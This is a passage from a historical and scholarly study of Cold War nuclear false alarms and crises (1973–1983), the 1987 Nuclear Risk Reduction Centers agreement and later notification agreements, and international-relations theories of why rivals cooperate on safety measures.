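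The two governments backed away from the confrontation through ordinary diplomacy and Soviet restraint. Dobrynin telephoned Kissinger angrily about the alert, and Kissinger assured him it would end the next day. The Politburo did not order a matching alert. Brezhnev's answer arrived at 3:40 p.m. on 25 October. He did not address the dispute about unilateral action and said he had sent 70 observers. The Security Council voted that day for a United Nations force to supervise the cease-fire, and Kissinger pressed Israel to let supplies through to the trapped army. The NATO allies had learned of the alert more than seven hours after it began, and they complained about the delay for days.

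### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

On the morning of 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), the joint American and Canadian warning center in Colorado, showed a massive Soviet missile attack. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon and at the headquarters of the bomber and missile forces in Nebraska. Missile crews went on higher alert, fighters took off from bases in the United States and Canada, and the president's airborne command post took off without him.

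The missiles on the screens came from a training scenario that had got into the live computer system. Officers checked the screens against data directly from the satellites and radars, which had detected nothing. Within about six minutes, the officers decided there was no attack.

The two kinds of sensor are useful together because they fail for different reasons. A satellite detects the heat of a rocket's engine soon after launch, and a radar detects the missile itself some minutes later. As an invented example, if each wrongly reported an attack in one out of 10,000 ten-minute periods, and the errors were independent, both would do so together in one period out of 100 million. The training data had bypassed this protection by entering the computers that drew the displays, so only people who went back to the separate sensors could benefit from it.

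Newspapers soon reported the alarm, and Brezhnev wrote to President Carter that mistakes of this kind were extremely dangerous. The American reply rejected his complaint. The exchange reflected poorly on the 1971 agreement. Article 3 required each side to report unidentified objects detected by its warning systems, but the objects on the NORAD screens did not exist, and the text did not mention false alarms produced by a warning system itself. Article 5, on reducing misinterpretation, arguably applied, because Soviet observers could have noticed American aircraft taking off for no visible reason. The published American documents show no notice to Moscow during the alarm.

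NORAD built a separate facility for testing, so that training data could not reach the live system again. The next failure, which had a different cause, came early on 3 June 1980, when displays in Nebraska showed two missiles coming from submarines, and then many more. The numbers changed erratically, and different command posts saw different numbers. Bomber crews started their engines, and the airborne command post for the Pacific took off.

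To check that its lines were working, NORAD's equipment constantly sent out messages in the same form as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A failed 46-cent chip had begun replacing some of the zeros with twos. The satellites and radars again showed nothing, and the displays disagreed with one another, which also pointed to a fault. The error recurred on 6 June, while engineers were trying to reproduce it. Afterward NORAD changed the test messages so that they no longer resembled an attack.

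One of these alarms may have nearly reached the president. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, later told colleagues that his military assistant had woken him at three in the morning to report 220 Soviet missiles, then called back to say 2,200. Brzezinski was about to telephone Carter when he learned from a third call that it was a false alarm. Accounts disagree about which alarm this was, but the hour fits June 1980 better.

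Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater investigated the warning system that autumn. They found that over eighteen months officers had held 147 conferences to judge whether something on their sensors might be a threat. In March 1980, for example, a Soviet submarine fired four missiles in training, and one seemed at first to be heading toward the United States. Advance notice of the launch could have calmed the officers, but Article 4 did not require it.

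### The Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983

By the autumn of 1983, a false alarm had become more dangerous, at least in Moscow. The United States was about to station Pershing II missiles in West Germany, and Soviet planners feared that they could hit command centers in the western Soviet Union within about ten minutes. In March, President Reagan had announced research into missile defense, and relations had worsened further after the Soviet Union shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007.

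Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a warning center south of Moscow received a signal that the United States had launched a missile. The computer then reported four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had minutes to tell his superiors whether the warning was genuine, and he told them it was false.

Petrov later gave several reasons. He thought an American attack would begin with hundreds of missiles, not five, and he distrusted the satellite system, which had entered service only the year before. He also said he had been far from certain. The ground radars, which could confirm an attack only some minutes after the satellites reported it, detected nothing. Investigators concluded that the satellite system had misidentified sunlight reflecting off high clouds as rocket engines.

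The evidence for this account is weaker than for the American cases. It became public in the 1990s through a Soviet general's memoirs and interviews with Petrov, and historians have no declassified Soviet file to check them against. Popular versions exaggerate in saying that Petrov alone prevented a nuclear war. He could not launch anything, and a false report from him would still have gone to senior officers and political leaders, who would probably have waited for radar confirmation. But those leaders would have had only a few minutes to decide, during one of the worst months of the Cold War.

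Moscow did not use the hotline to ask Washington about the launches, although Article 5 of the 1971 agreement expressly allowed such a request. Asking would have revealed that the new satellites were unreliable. Washington would also have had to receive the question, understand it and send an answer that the Soviet leaders believed before the supposed missiles landed.

### Able Archer

Six weeks later, from 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO staff in Western Europe rehearsed requesting permission to use nuclear weapons and then ordering their use. This annual exercise, called Able Archer 83 that year, mostly involved headquarters and messages, but the 1983 version included new message formats and a simulated move through every level of alert. Since 1981, Soviet intelligence had been running an operation to look for signs that the West was preparing a surprise attack, and some of these signs resembled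 what NATO was practicing.

The Soviet air force put some nuclear-capable units in Poland and East Germany on higher alert. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, noticed unusual activity. When his commander asked whether American forces should raise their alert in response, Perroots advised against it. The exercise ended on schedule and the Soviet units stood down.

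How close this came to war depends on what Soviet leaders believed. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which reviews American intelligence for the White House, took the more alarming view in a secret 1990 report, concluding that some Soviet leaders and commanders had genuinely feared an attack and that the United States might have put relations on a hair trigger without meaning to. The board cited the air alert, a halt to routine flights, and reports that helicopters had carried nuclear warheads from storage to units that could use them. It thought Perroots had made the right decision by luck, because he did not know how serious the Soviet preparations were. The government released most of the report in 2015.

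An American intelligence estimate of May 1984 had concluded the opposite, that Soviet leaders did not see a real danger of imminent war. The historian Simon Miles, who worked in the archives of former Warsaw Pact countries, also argues that there was no war scare. Soviet and East European intelligence had watched earlier versions of the exercise, knew roughly when it would happen, and recognized it as an exercise. An East German spy at NATO headquarters, Rainer Rupp, later said he had reported that no attack was coming. Miles finds precautions by particular units but nothing like a general preparation for war.

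Both readings accept that some Soviet aircraft went on alert, and a commander can load weapons as a precaution without expecting to use them. Miles has the better evidence about what Soviet headquarters knew, but no published Politburo records establish what the ailing Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, thought that week. If Perroots had recommended an American alert, Soviet officers would have seen real bombers prepare during a simulated nuclear war, and knowing the exercise schedule might have reassured them much less.

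No agreement required NATO to announce Able Archer. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, governments in Europe had promised to give notice of maneuvers by more than 25,000 troops, but Able Archer was a rehearsal by headquarters staff, so the promise did not cover it. The 1971 agreement dealt with accidents and unexplained incidents, and the exercise was neither. There is no sign that anyone used the hotline.

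### What stopped each scare

| Scare | What went wrong | Agreed measure that applied | Use of the measure | What ended the danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 1973 | Each side misread the other's threats and troop movements | 1973 prevention agreement; hotline | Brezhnev protested over the hotline; Washington cited Article II as a warning; talks went mainly through the embassy | Soviet restraint, American pressure on Israel, a United Nations force |
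| 9 November 1979 | Training data entered the live warning system | 1971 agreement, arguably Article 5 | No known notice during the alarm | Comparison with satellites and radars |
| 3 and 6 June 1980 | A chip put false numbers into test messages | 1971 agreement, arguably Article 5 | No known notice | Comparison with satellites and radars; displays that disagreed |
| 26 September 1983 | Satellites mistook sunlight for missile launches | 1971 agreement, Article 5; hotline | None | Petrov's judgment, then the silence of the radars |
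| November 1983 | A nuclear exercise resembled preparations for war | Hotline only | None known | Perroots's advice; the exercise ended on schedule |

By this count, the agreements ended none of the five scares. Technical cross-checks ended the two American alarms, and an officer's judgment, backed by radar, ended the Soviet one. During Able Archer a general chose not to respond, though how much danger he averted is uncertain. In October 1973 political leaders chose to stop escalating. They used the hotline for part of their argument but settled it elsewhere.

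The count of scares may understate the agreements' effect, because it omits any scares they prevented. In October 1973, for example, the naval rules agreed the year before may have helped prevent collisions between the fleets crowded into the eastern Mediterranean. A collision on the night of the alert could have seemed to confirm both sides' fears.

The alarm of November 1979 lasted about six minutes, hardly long enough to send and translate a hotline message. Each country had to catch errors in its own warning systems before diplomacy could begin. Article 1 of the 1971 agreement added little here, because both countries already had strong reasons to want reliable satellites and radars.

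## Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, 1982 to 1991

In March 1981 Senator Sam Nunn, a Democrat from Georgia, asked General Richard Ellis, who commanded the American bomber and missile forces, to study how a third party might start a nuclear war between the superpowers. Another country or a terrorist group might explode a nuclear weapon on American or Soviet soil, and the victim might retaliate against the wrong enemy. Ellis's staff concluded that both superpowers needed to get much better at identifying who had attacked them.

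On 13 May 1982 Nunn offered an amendment to a defense bill that would order the Pentagon to study remedies. His cosponsors included John Warner, now a Republican senator, who had negotiated and signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement ten years earlier. The amendment, as printed in the Congressional Record's *Excerpt from Senate Debate of S. 2248, DOD Authorization for FY 83* (1982), asked for a study of a single multinational military center that would watch for nuclear weapons in the hands of third parties and help contain their use. The State Department's *United States Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NRRC)* (2012) describes the proposal as a pair of "crisis control centers" in Washington and Moscow, but the idea of two national offices came later.

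### From crisis center to message office

Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger reported back in April 1983. He supported four smaller measures, including the facsimile machines that the two governments agreed to add to the hotline in 1984, but not a center. The Pentagon thought a multinational center in a neutral country was unworkable and a Soviet-American one was premature. The Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (1984) lists the Pentagon's reasons. Soviet officers might use a center to spy or to plant false information. The center might also become a "cumbersome, extra layer" in decisions that leaders had to make quickly. It would also give Moscow a legitimate way to raise any crisis, including those that Soviet involvement would make worse. In October 1973, for example, Brezhnev could have used a center to press his proposal for a joint Soviet-American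 force in Egypt.

Nunn and Warner had meanwhile set up a working group of former officials. One member, James Schlesinger, had helped decide on the 1973 alert. Another, William Perry, had been through one of NORAD's false alarms as a Pentagon official and cited it in arguing for a joint center, according to CISAC's *Next Steps in the Creation of an Accidental Nuclear War Prevention Center*. On 23 November 1983, twelve days after Able Archer ended, the group proposed a center in each capital, staffed around the clock, with liaison officers from the other side. It hoped the two countries would eventually staff the centers jointly.

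A Senate resolution of February 1984 suggested that the centers could plan for nuclear incidents caused by third parties and keep the two governments in contact during them. The centers could also share information about terrorists seeking nuclear weapons, explain military activities that might look threatening in a crisis, and discuss nuclear doctrine. The State Department preferred to try Weinberger's measures first.

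By 1986 even supporters of the centers were proposing a smaller role for them. Blechman and Krepon (1986), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, a report for a Washington research institute, recommended that the centers begin as clearinghouses for notifications and leave disputes to diplomats and the hotline. Barry Blechman had served on the working group. He and Michael Krepon acknowledged the dangers of disinformation and lost intelligence, but argued that these came with any dealings with the Soviet Union. This argument answers the fear of deception better than the fear of delay, because an embassy can also pass on false information, but only a new office would add a step to a decision.

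American and Soviet officials next gave up joint staffing, which they had explored, because the centers would contain sensitive military communications equipment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Reagan, Soviet Aide OK Modest Nuclear Accord*. Some American commentators suspected that the Reagan administration had shrunk the plan in order to limit Congress's influence on the talks. Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, point instead to CIA reports of the negotiations, in which the American delegation suggested several roles for the centers, including giving notice of military exercises, and the Soviet delegation insisted on keeping to nuclear matters.

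Both explanations could be partly right. The Pentagon had opposed a crisis role since 1983, and Moscow then narrowed the list of notices. Moscow's change may have done more harm, since Able Archer had shown how alarming an exercise could look.

### The agreement of 15 September 1987

Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader since March 1985, agreed at their Geneva summit that November to have experts study the idea. The experts met twice in 1986. Formal negotiations took only three days, one in January 1987 and two in May. Shultz, the American secretary of state, and Eduard Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister, signed the agreement at the White House on 15 September.

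The agreement, which the State Department has published, required each government to open a center in its own capital, under its own control and with whatever staff it thought appropriate. The Americans put their center in the State Department, and the Soviets put theirs in the Ministry of Defense. Representatives of the two centers would meet at least once a year. Either government could withdraw from the agreement on twelve months' notice.

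Almost everything in the protocol on equipment came from the modernized hotline, including the encryption and the terms of payment. Two satellite circuits, one American-backed and one Soviet, would connect fax machines of the same make. A separate text channel would let the operators discuss transmissions.

The other protocol required the centers to send only two types of notice, both about planned missile launches. The two countries already owed each other these notices under the 1971 accidents agreement and the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea. The two sides would agree on a fixed format for the notices. A government that had an accident with a nuclear weapon would still report it over the hotline. The protocol also allowed each side to send other messages "as a display of good will", without specifying a subject.

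The State Department explains that the centers were never meant to manage crises. They could therefore do very little of what Nunn had wanted in 1982, but the Pentagon also had few reasons to object to them.

### One launch notice

On 31 May 1988, during Reagan's visit to Moscow, Shultz and Shevardnadze signed an agreement that closed the gaps in the 1971 duty to announce launches, though only for long-range missiles. Each side now had to announce every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile at least 24 hours ahead, wherever the missile would land. The notice had to give the planned date, the launch area and the area of impact. For a submarine launch, each side had to name only the sea or the quarter of the ocean, so the notice did not reveal the submarine's position.

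If the US Air Force planned to test a Minuteman missile in 1998 from Vandenberg, California, to Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific, an officer at the State Department's center would enter the date, launch area and impact area coordinates in the agreed format, in English. The officer would do this at least a day before the test. The equipment encrypted the message and sent it as two signals, one by land line to West Virginia and the other to Maryland. From there they traveled over separate satellites to ground stations at Vladimir and Dubna, then by land line to the Russian center, where officers translated the message and passed it to their government. Hal Kowalski, who directed the American center, described this route at its tenth anniversary. The US government's news service reported his remarks in the USIS Washington File's *Transcript* (1998). A message usually took 30 to 45 seconds to arrive.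 The equipment could have been faster, but Kowalski saw no benefit in delivering a message in 15 seconds.

His question makes sense because the notice arrives a day before anyone needs it. When Russian sensors detect a missile rising from California, the officers on duty can compare it with the notice they already have. The notice remains valid for four days, which allows for delays caused by bad weather. If the missile comes from somewhere else or heads toward Russia, the notice is no reassurance. A government planning an attack would gain little by sending a false notice, because a notice of one test would cover only one missile on a known path, and notices of hundreds of tests would themselves cause alarm.

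The launch notices required by the 1988 agreement would have covered the Soviet submarine launches that worried American officers in March 1980. They could not have helped with the false alarms of 1979, June 1980 or 1983, because there were no missiles to announce. A notice also has to get from the center to the officers who watch the sensors, and the agreement left that step to each government.

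### What the message totals count

Officials opened the American center on 22 March 1988. It began regular work on 1 April and sent its first treaty notification five days later. The Americans probably sent this notice under the older duties, because the two governments did not sign the launch agreement until eight weeks afterward. However, Eric Newsom, the acting assistant secretary of state responsible for the center, said at its anniversary in 1998 that the launch agreement had required the notice. The Soviets did not send their first notification until 2 June, perhaps partly because their tests from Central Asia to Kamchatka had not required notice before.

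Most of the centers' early work came from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Reagan and Gorbachev signed on 8 December 1987. The treaty abolished both countries' land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers and required the two governments to send treaty notices through the centers. According to John Holum, another State Department official, one government announces where it will dismantle its weapons, and the other may photograph the place by satellite. If the other government still has doubts, it can send inspectors at short notice, announcing their arrival through the centers too.

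In the nine months to the end of 1988, the two centers sent each other a combined total of about 1,800 treaty messages, or six to seven a day. According to the State Department, almost all of them concerned the INF Treaty, so launch notices, the centers' original task, can have made up only a small share.

The 1997 figure of 15,000 notifications is much broader, because it includes everything the American center sent and received that year under nearly 20 agreements, over networks that linked it directly or indirectly with more than 100 countries. The center had joined a European security organization's communications network in November 1991, and it later began handling notices about tanks, chemical weapons and the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of July 1991. The two totals therefore do not show that messages between Washington and Moscow increased eightfold. Even a rise in messages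 with Moscow alone would mainly reflect treaties that required more notices.

### The 1989 agreement on dangerous military activities

The centers had no rules for troops and aircraft that met near a border. On 12 June 1989 Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and General Mikhail Moiseyev, chief of the Soviet General Staff, signed an agreement in Moscow to deal with such encounters. It covered four dangers: straying into the other country's territory, using lasers in a way that could injure people or damage equipment, interfering with command networks, and disrupting operations in areas where the two sides had agreed to take special care.

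Annexes to the 1989 agreement gave the radio frequencies, signals and phrases that commanders could use to reach each other directly. Reports of incidents went through defense attachés, and a joint military commission met every year. Both arrangements followed the 1972 naval agreement. The 1989 agreement took effect on 1 January 1990, less than two months after the Berlin Wall opened, so it was hardly tested during the Cold War.

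### The message of 11 September 2001

No treaty required the centers' best-known message. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States moved its forces to DEFCON 3, the same level as in October 1973. The Pentagon's own link to the Russian military was down, so Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage had the center tell Moscow that the alert was due to an emergency and was "not directed at Russia". DEFCON 3 is two steps below the highest alert level, although the State Department's history describes it as the highest.

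In 1973, by contrast, the American reply to Brezhnev reached the Soviet embassy six hours after the alert order. The comparison overstates the centers' value, though, because the 1973 alert responded to a Soviet threat, while the 2001 alert had nothing to do with Russia. President Vladimir Putin was the first foreign leader to telephone President George W. Bush after the attacks, and he offered help. A government that friendly would probably have believed the American explanation through any channel.

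Gottemoeller and Zhukov think the centers have reduced the risk of miscalculation. They compare the 2001 message with an incident in January 1995, when Norway told the Russian Foreign Ministry about a scientific rocket but the notice never reached the officers watching for missiles. President Boris Yeltsin and his commanders then spent several minutes considering whether to activate the equipment for ordering a nuclear strike. Gottemoeller and Zhukov argue that a notice through the Russian center would have reached the right people. That is plausible, since the center was inside the Defense Ministry, but a better line from abroad cannot by itself prevent a notice from getting lost within the Russian government, as it did in 1995.

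Rose Gottemoeller has a stake in the subject because she ran the State Department bureau that housed the American center. Still, she acknowledges in the assessment that the number of messages does not prove the danger has fallen, that there is little public evidence of cause and effect, and that the centers were not a solution to deliberate nuclear threats.

The assessment is more persuasive about the centers' unplanned benefits. Because the centers only carried messages and did not negotiate, governments could keep adding agreements to their work, including some unrelated to nuclear weapons. Governments also authorize routine notices in advance, so staff can send each one without asking a minister. In 1967, by contrast, each hotline message between Johnson and Kosygin required the attention of the leaders and their advisers. Operators test the line every two hours by contacting each other.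 A smaller benefit was that in the 1990s Strobe Talbott, later the deputy secretary of state, used the U.S. center's satellite connection to watch Russian television in his office.

### The centers and the arms reductions

At the signing in 1987, Shevardnadze called the agreement "a sign which may be a prelude to more important agreements" (Reagan Library, 1987). Kennedy had expressed a similar hope for the hotline in 1963, but the Soviet arsenal then grew for more than twenty years. A treaty that abolished whole types of missile followed the 1987 agreement in less than three months.

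The centers are unlikely to have led to that treaty. The two sides had nearly finished negotiating it when they signed the centers agreement, and they signed the treaty almost four months before the centers opened. The talks on the centers could in principle have built some trust beforehand, but they involved only three days of formal negotiation, while hundreds of officials had been meeting for years to discuss the missiles.

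Better relations explain the timing of both agreements more convincingly. The working group had published its plan in 1983, but Moscow and Washington took it up only after Gorbachev came to power. In February 1987 he dropped the demand that a treaty on intermediate-range missiles wait for limits on American missile defense. Yet accident measures did not always depend on good relations, since the two governments had agreed to upgrade the hotline in 1984 despite poor relations. Improving a link that both already used was evidently easier than creating a new institution.

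Fear of war may also have encouraged both the centers and the reductions. Gottemoeller and Zhukov quote the 1983 diary of Anatoly Chernyaev, a Soviet official who worried that one superpower leader's nervous breakdown could destroy the world. Chernyaev later became Gorbachev's chief foreign policy adviser, and Gottemoeller and Zhukov suggest that such fears may have contributed to the Soviet search for limits. One diary is slight evidence, but if they are right, the danger of accidental or inadvertent war helped bring about arms reductions even though the accident agreements did not.

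The centers made the reductions easier to carry out. In a joint statement that the State Department published in 2007, the American and Russian governments said the centers had opened in time to begin implementing the INF Treaty and START. Short-notice treaty inspections require a fast, reliable communication channel. Without the centers, the negotiators would have had to set one up, but that might not have delayed them much, since the centers themselves began regular operation less than seven months after the agreement to create them was signed.

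## How scholars explained cooperation between rivals, 1985 to 1994

While American and Soviet officials were negotiating the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, political scientists were debating why rival states cooperate. They drew most of their examples from trade and arms treaties, and hardly any from hotlines or naval rules, but their theories help explain how two governments could agree on safety measures while each was adding to its arsenal.

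The argument began with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both cheat than if both cooperate. An essay for students, *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), gives typical payoffs. Each player loses 1 if both cooperate and 5 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater loses nothing and the other player loses 10.

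A 1985 issue of the journal *World Politics*, on "cooperation under anarchy", argued that repetition could solve the problem. Anarchy here means only that no world government enforces promises. Over three rounds, two players who always cheat lose 15 each, and two who always cooperate lose 3 each. A player who expects more rounds may therefore cooperate to keep the other's cooperation. But the players must not know which round is the last. Nobody can punish cheating in the last round, so both will cheat in it, which removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. The superpowers cooperated in this way over spy satellites, each leaving the other's alone, knowing that it could lose its own.

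### Grieco's objection

Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation*, objected that this theory dealt only with the fear of being cheated. A partner who keeps every promise may still gain more from an agreement, grow stronger and become a threat. Grieco belonged to the realist school, which holds that states without a government above them must put their own security first. He expected a state to turn down a deal that would benefit it if the deal benefited its partner more. He expressed a state's utility, U, as

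U = V − k(W − V)

where V is the state's own payoff, W is its partner's, and k is its sensitivity to the gap between them. When the partner gets more, the state subtracts k times the difference. When k is zero, the state cares only about absolute gains. Grieco thought k was always above zero, even between allies, and higher between enemies.

Suppose, for illustration, that a safety measure cuts the yearly chance of war by 0.001, war would cost each side 10,000, and compliance costs each side 1 a year. The lower risk is worth 0.001 × 10,000 = 10 a year, so each side gains G = 9. Suppose the measure also shifts an advantage d to the rival, perhaps because the rival's inspectors learn more. The state then gains V = 9 − d and the rival gains W = 9 + d. The gap is 2d, so U = 9 − d − 2kd, and the state agrees only if d is below 9/(1 + 2k).

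| Sensitivity k | The state agrees if d is below | U when d = 0 | U when d = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| 1 | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 9 | −9 |

Even a very suspicious state accepts a measure that gives the rival no advantage, but it refuses when the rival's advantage (d) is 2, although it would still gain 7 in absolute terms.

Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, found two faults in Grieco's reasoning. First, Grieco had not compared cooperation with what would happen without it. A state facing destruction by a common enemy will join an alliance even if its ally gains far more. The worked example avoids this fault by counting all gains relative to the situation without the measure. Second, Grieco had written that a state would refuse whenever its partner gained more, but his formula is less strict. If a state gets 25, its partner gets 60 and k is 0.7, then U = 25 − 0.7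 × 35 = 0.5, and the state agrees. The formula is more believable than the written claim, since few governments would give up a large benefit because their partner gained slightly more.

Lieshout also proposed that sensitivity (k) is highest between states of nearly equal power, especially when they cannot predict each other's behavior. If so, k should have been rising around 1970, as the Soviet Union caught up with the United States in long-range missiles. Yet the two countries signed the agreements on nuclear accidents and incidents at sea in 1971 and 1972. This is much easier to explain if those agreements left d close to zero than if the two governments had stopped caring about relative gains.

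### Replies to Grieco

Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, agreed that concern about relative gains makes cooperation harder between two states in a prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs above show why. If both players cooperate, each loses 1 and neither gets ahead. But a player who cheats a cooperating partner ends up 10 ahead, so at k = 1 cheating is worth 10 instead of 0. If each player responds to any cheating by never cooperating again, cooperation can last at k = 0 when the chance of another round is at least 20 percent. The required chance rises to 73 percent at k = 1 and 91 percent at k = 4.

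Snidal argued that relative gains matter much less when the situation is not a prisoner's dilemma or when more than two states compete. The Cold War was close to a contest between two states, which made cooperation harder, but announcing a missile test is not a prisoner's dilemma. A government that skips the notice saves very little work and may frighten a country that could destroy it, so it has good reason to send the notice even if the other side is careless about sending its own.

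Robert Powell, also in 1991, asked why a government would care about a gap. In his model governments want only absolute gains, but a rival that gains more today may use the advantage to attack tomorrow. If war is so destructive that no likely advantage would make it worthwhile, the gap is harmless and the two can cooperate. Powell concluded in 1994 that scholars had confused cause and effect. A state's concern about relative gains results from the danger it faces, so k needs explaining and is not a fixed trait.

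Applied to nuclear rivals, Powell's argument implies that one side's advantage is dangerous only if it could make a nuclear war worth fighting. An advantage in teleprinters or naval prestige could not do that, but knowing where the other side keeps its missiles might, if it let a government destroy most of them in a first strike. George Kistiakowsky worried in 1958 that inspection could create this danger, which explains why the two governments could share a communications link much more easily than a map of their bases.

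In a later exchange, *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal 1993), Grieco replied that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument instead of confronting it. He thought Powell's model was constructive but left out other reasons states are sensitive to gaps in gains. He had a point about Powell, because a stronger rival can also extract concessions without fighting.

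Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, later argued that relative gains can block an agreement only when states can neither promise credibly not to exploit a future advantage nor divide the benefits in a way that preserves the balance between them. If the side that gains more can compensate the other, this obstacle disappears. Fearon examined the trade disputes that Grieco and another scholar had offered as evidence, and found that governments bargained hard but showed little sign of fearing military threats or economic extortion. Relative gains may therefore block agreements outside military affairs less often than Grieco thought.

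The 2024 essay rejects the whole debate. It treats international bargaining as the division of a fixed good, like a dollar, in which one side's gain is always the other's loss. This is reasonable for a disputed border but not for a false alarm, because both governments gain when they avoid an accidental nuclear war.

Charles Glaser's *Realists as Optimists* (1994) made a realist argument for cooperation. An arms race can leave a state less secure, because a frightened rival builds more weapons or becomes more ready to strike first. A self-interested state may therefore do better by accepting limits and showing through its restraint that it does not intend to attack. Cooperation has risks too, such as falling behind a rival that cheats, so the choice depends on which risks are greater. Glaser later listed the article among the fullest statements of "defensive realism", the view that states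 can often become more secure through restraint.

John Mearsheimer, a more pessimistic realist, complained that the theory in Glaser's 2010 book set out what states should do but did not explain what they actually do. The 2024 essay adds that Glaser avoided describing what cooperation through self-help would look like as an institution. The Incidents at Sea Agreement is an example of such an institution, since it gave two rival navies a yearly meeting to settle their complaints and required little of either. Mearsheimer's criticism is harder to answer with the accident measures, because they required so little restraint that a government could have signed them while rejecting most of Glaser's advice.

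### Nye on learning

These theories mostly take a government's estimate of the danger as given. In 1987 the political scientist Joseph Nye asked how such estimates change. He divided the US-Soviet nuclear relationship into five subjects: the destructive power of the weapons, the problems of controlling them, their spread to other countries, the stability of the arms race, and the structure of each side's forces. He found that the two governments had learned more about some subjects than others, and that agreed rules had both resulted from learning and led to more of it.

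Nye distinguished simple learning, in which a government finds a better way to reach the same goal, from complex learning, in which it changes its goals after seeing that they conflict. The hotline is an example of simple learning because it was a faster way to do what the embassies already did. John McNaughton's speech about coded locks came closer to complex learning, since he treated better Soviet control over Soviet warheads as an American interest.

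A government that has learned is difficult to distinguish from one that is only responding to new circumstances. The hotline is fairly good evidence of the learning Nye described, because the weapons barely changed between Moscow's refusal in the summer of 1962 and its acceptance the following April. But the American offer did change, so the missile crisis may not fully explain why Moscow accepted.

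Nye had also helped popularize the name "owls" for people who worried mainly about war through accident or misjudgment, as opposed to hawks, who feared weakness, and doves, who feared the weapons. *The Owls' Agenda for Avoiding Nuclear War*, an article from the same period, called the usual debate about numbers and types of weapons far too narrow. Whether President Reagan finished his buildup or the superpowers cut their arsenals in half, each would still have thousands of strategic weapons. This suggests that safety measures were worth having whatever happened to the arms race, and that both governments therefore had a reason not to wait for arms control.

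### Why notifications passed and arms limits stalled

Fearon pointed out that governments must first bargain over the terms of an agreement and then enforce it. Measures to prevent accidental war made both easier.

A government that cheats on an agreement gains until the other side notices, then loses the other side's cooperation. Agreements are therefore easiest to enforce when cheating gains little and is detected quickly. If one side launches a missile without notice, the other side's sensors detect it within minutes. Extra warheads inside a missile don't show up on satellite photographs, and Moscow would not admit inspectors to look for them. When the American envoy Averell Harriman denied that inspectors would spy, Khrushchev answered that you cannot stop a mouse in a room from going for the cheese. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere avoided this problem because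 each side could detect the other's tests from outside the country and resume its own.

Enforcement was not the main obstacle to arms limits, however. In Fearon's view it was bargaining. His model has two possible deals, each favoring one side, and each government holds out in the hope that the other will give way. While they wait, both lose the benefits of agreeing. When the two sides are alike, each gives way at a yearly rate of

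r(y + c)/(x − y)

where x is the yearly value of the better deal to a government, y the value of the worse one, c the yearly cost of having no agreement, and r the rate at which the government discounts the future. Suppose r is 5 percent and c is 0.5. If the better deal is worth 0.51 a year and the worse one 0.49, each side gives way at a rate of about 2.5 a year, and the average wait is around ten weeks. If the two deals are worth 0.9 and 0.1, the average wait is about 13 years. These values are invented, but they show how much the delay depends on the difference between the two deals.

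Governments have little to gain by holding out over the format of a launch notice, which helps explain why formal negotiations on the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers took only three days. According to Fearon, the main difficulty in SALT was who would back down on which missiles to count and at what levels. Both sides had much to gain by holding out, because the terms would shape the balance of forces for years.

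The model also complicates the 1985 theorists' view that a long future makes cooperation easier. A long future makes agreements easier to enforce, but it also leads patient governments to hold out longer for good terms, because those terms will last longer. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles reasoned this way in June 1955. He wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not "cheaply" give up the bargaining power this gave it. Eisenhower and Dulles knew the arms race was costly, but they thought the Soviet Union would have to give way first.

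Weapons also matter in disputes that never lead to war. *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon 2018) describes a model in which states arm partly because their arms influence how they settle other issues. In the model, rivals can agree to limit their military competition, but only within a "war constraint", which roughly means that neither side may become so weak that the other would rather attack.

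Grieco's formula shows the same contrast more simply. Suppose a limit on warheads is worth 35 to each side, compared with 9 for the safety measure in the earlier example, but shifts 10 from the state to its rival. The state then gets 25 and the rival gets 45. At k = 4 the state's utility is 25 − 4 × (45 − 25) = −55, so it refuses. It would still accept the safety measure if that gave the rival no advantage.

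### The objection that the measures constrained nothing

In 1996 George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that governments comply with most treaties because those treaties mainly commit them to what they would have done anyway. They called this shallow cooperation. They noted that US-Soviet arms agreements had not dramatically changed either side's arms policies. The agreements to prevent accidental war seem to have required even less change.

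This objection is right that the measures required little sacrifice, but such measures can still be useful, as the hotline was in June 1967. The naval rules also constrained conduct a little. American negotiators resisted fixed distances and rules for submarines, which they would hardly have done if they had thought the text meaningless.

Fearon doubts that enforcement problems kept US-Soviet cooperation shallow. If they had, leaders should have regretted the better deals they were missing and looked for ways to enforce them. He finds some evidence of this from the years before satellites made monitoring easier. But several of Eisenhower's officials believed that the United States would be safer building more weapons than signing an agreement, no matter how well it could check Soviet compliance.

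The objection is stronger against any claim that accident measures point to wider cooperation. A government that gives up little for a measure shows only that it values the measure more than what it gave up. It might still refuse to give up far more for an even larger benefit, particularly if its rival gained more.

### Brinkmanship

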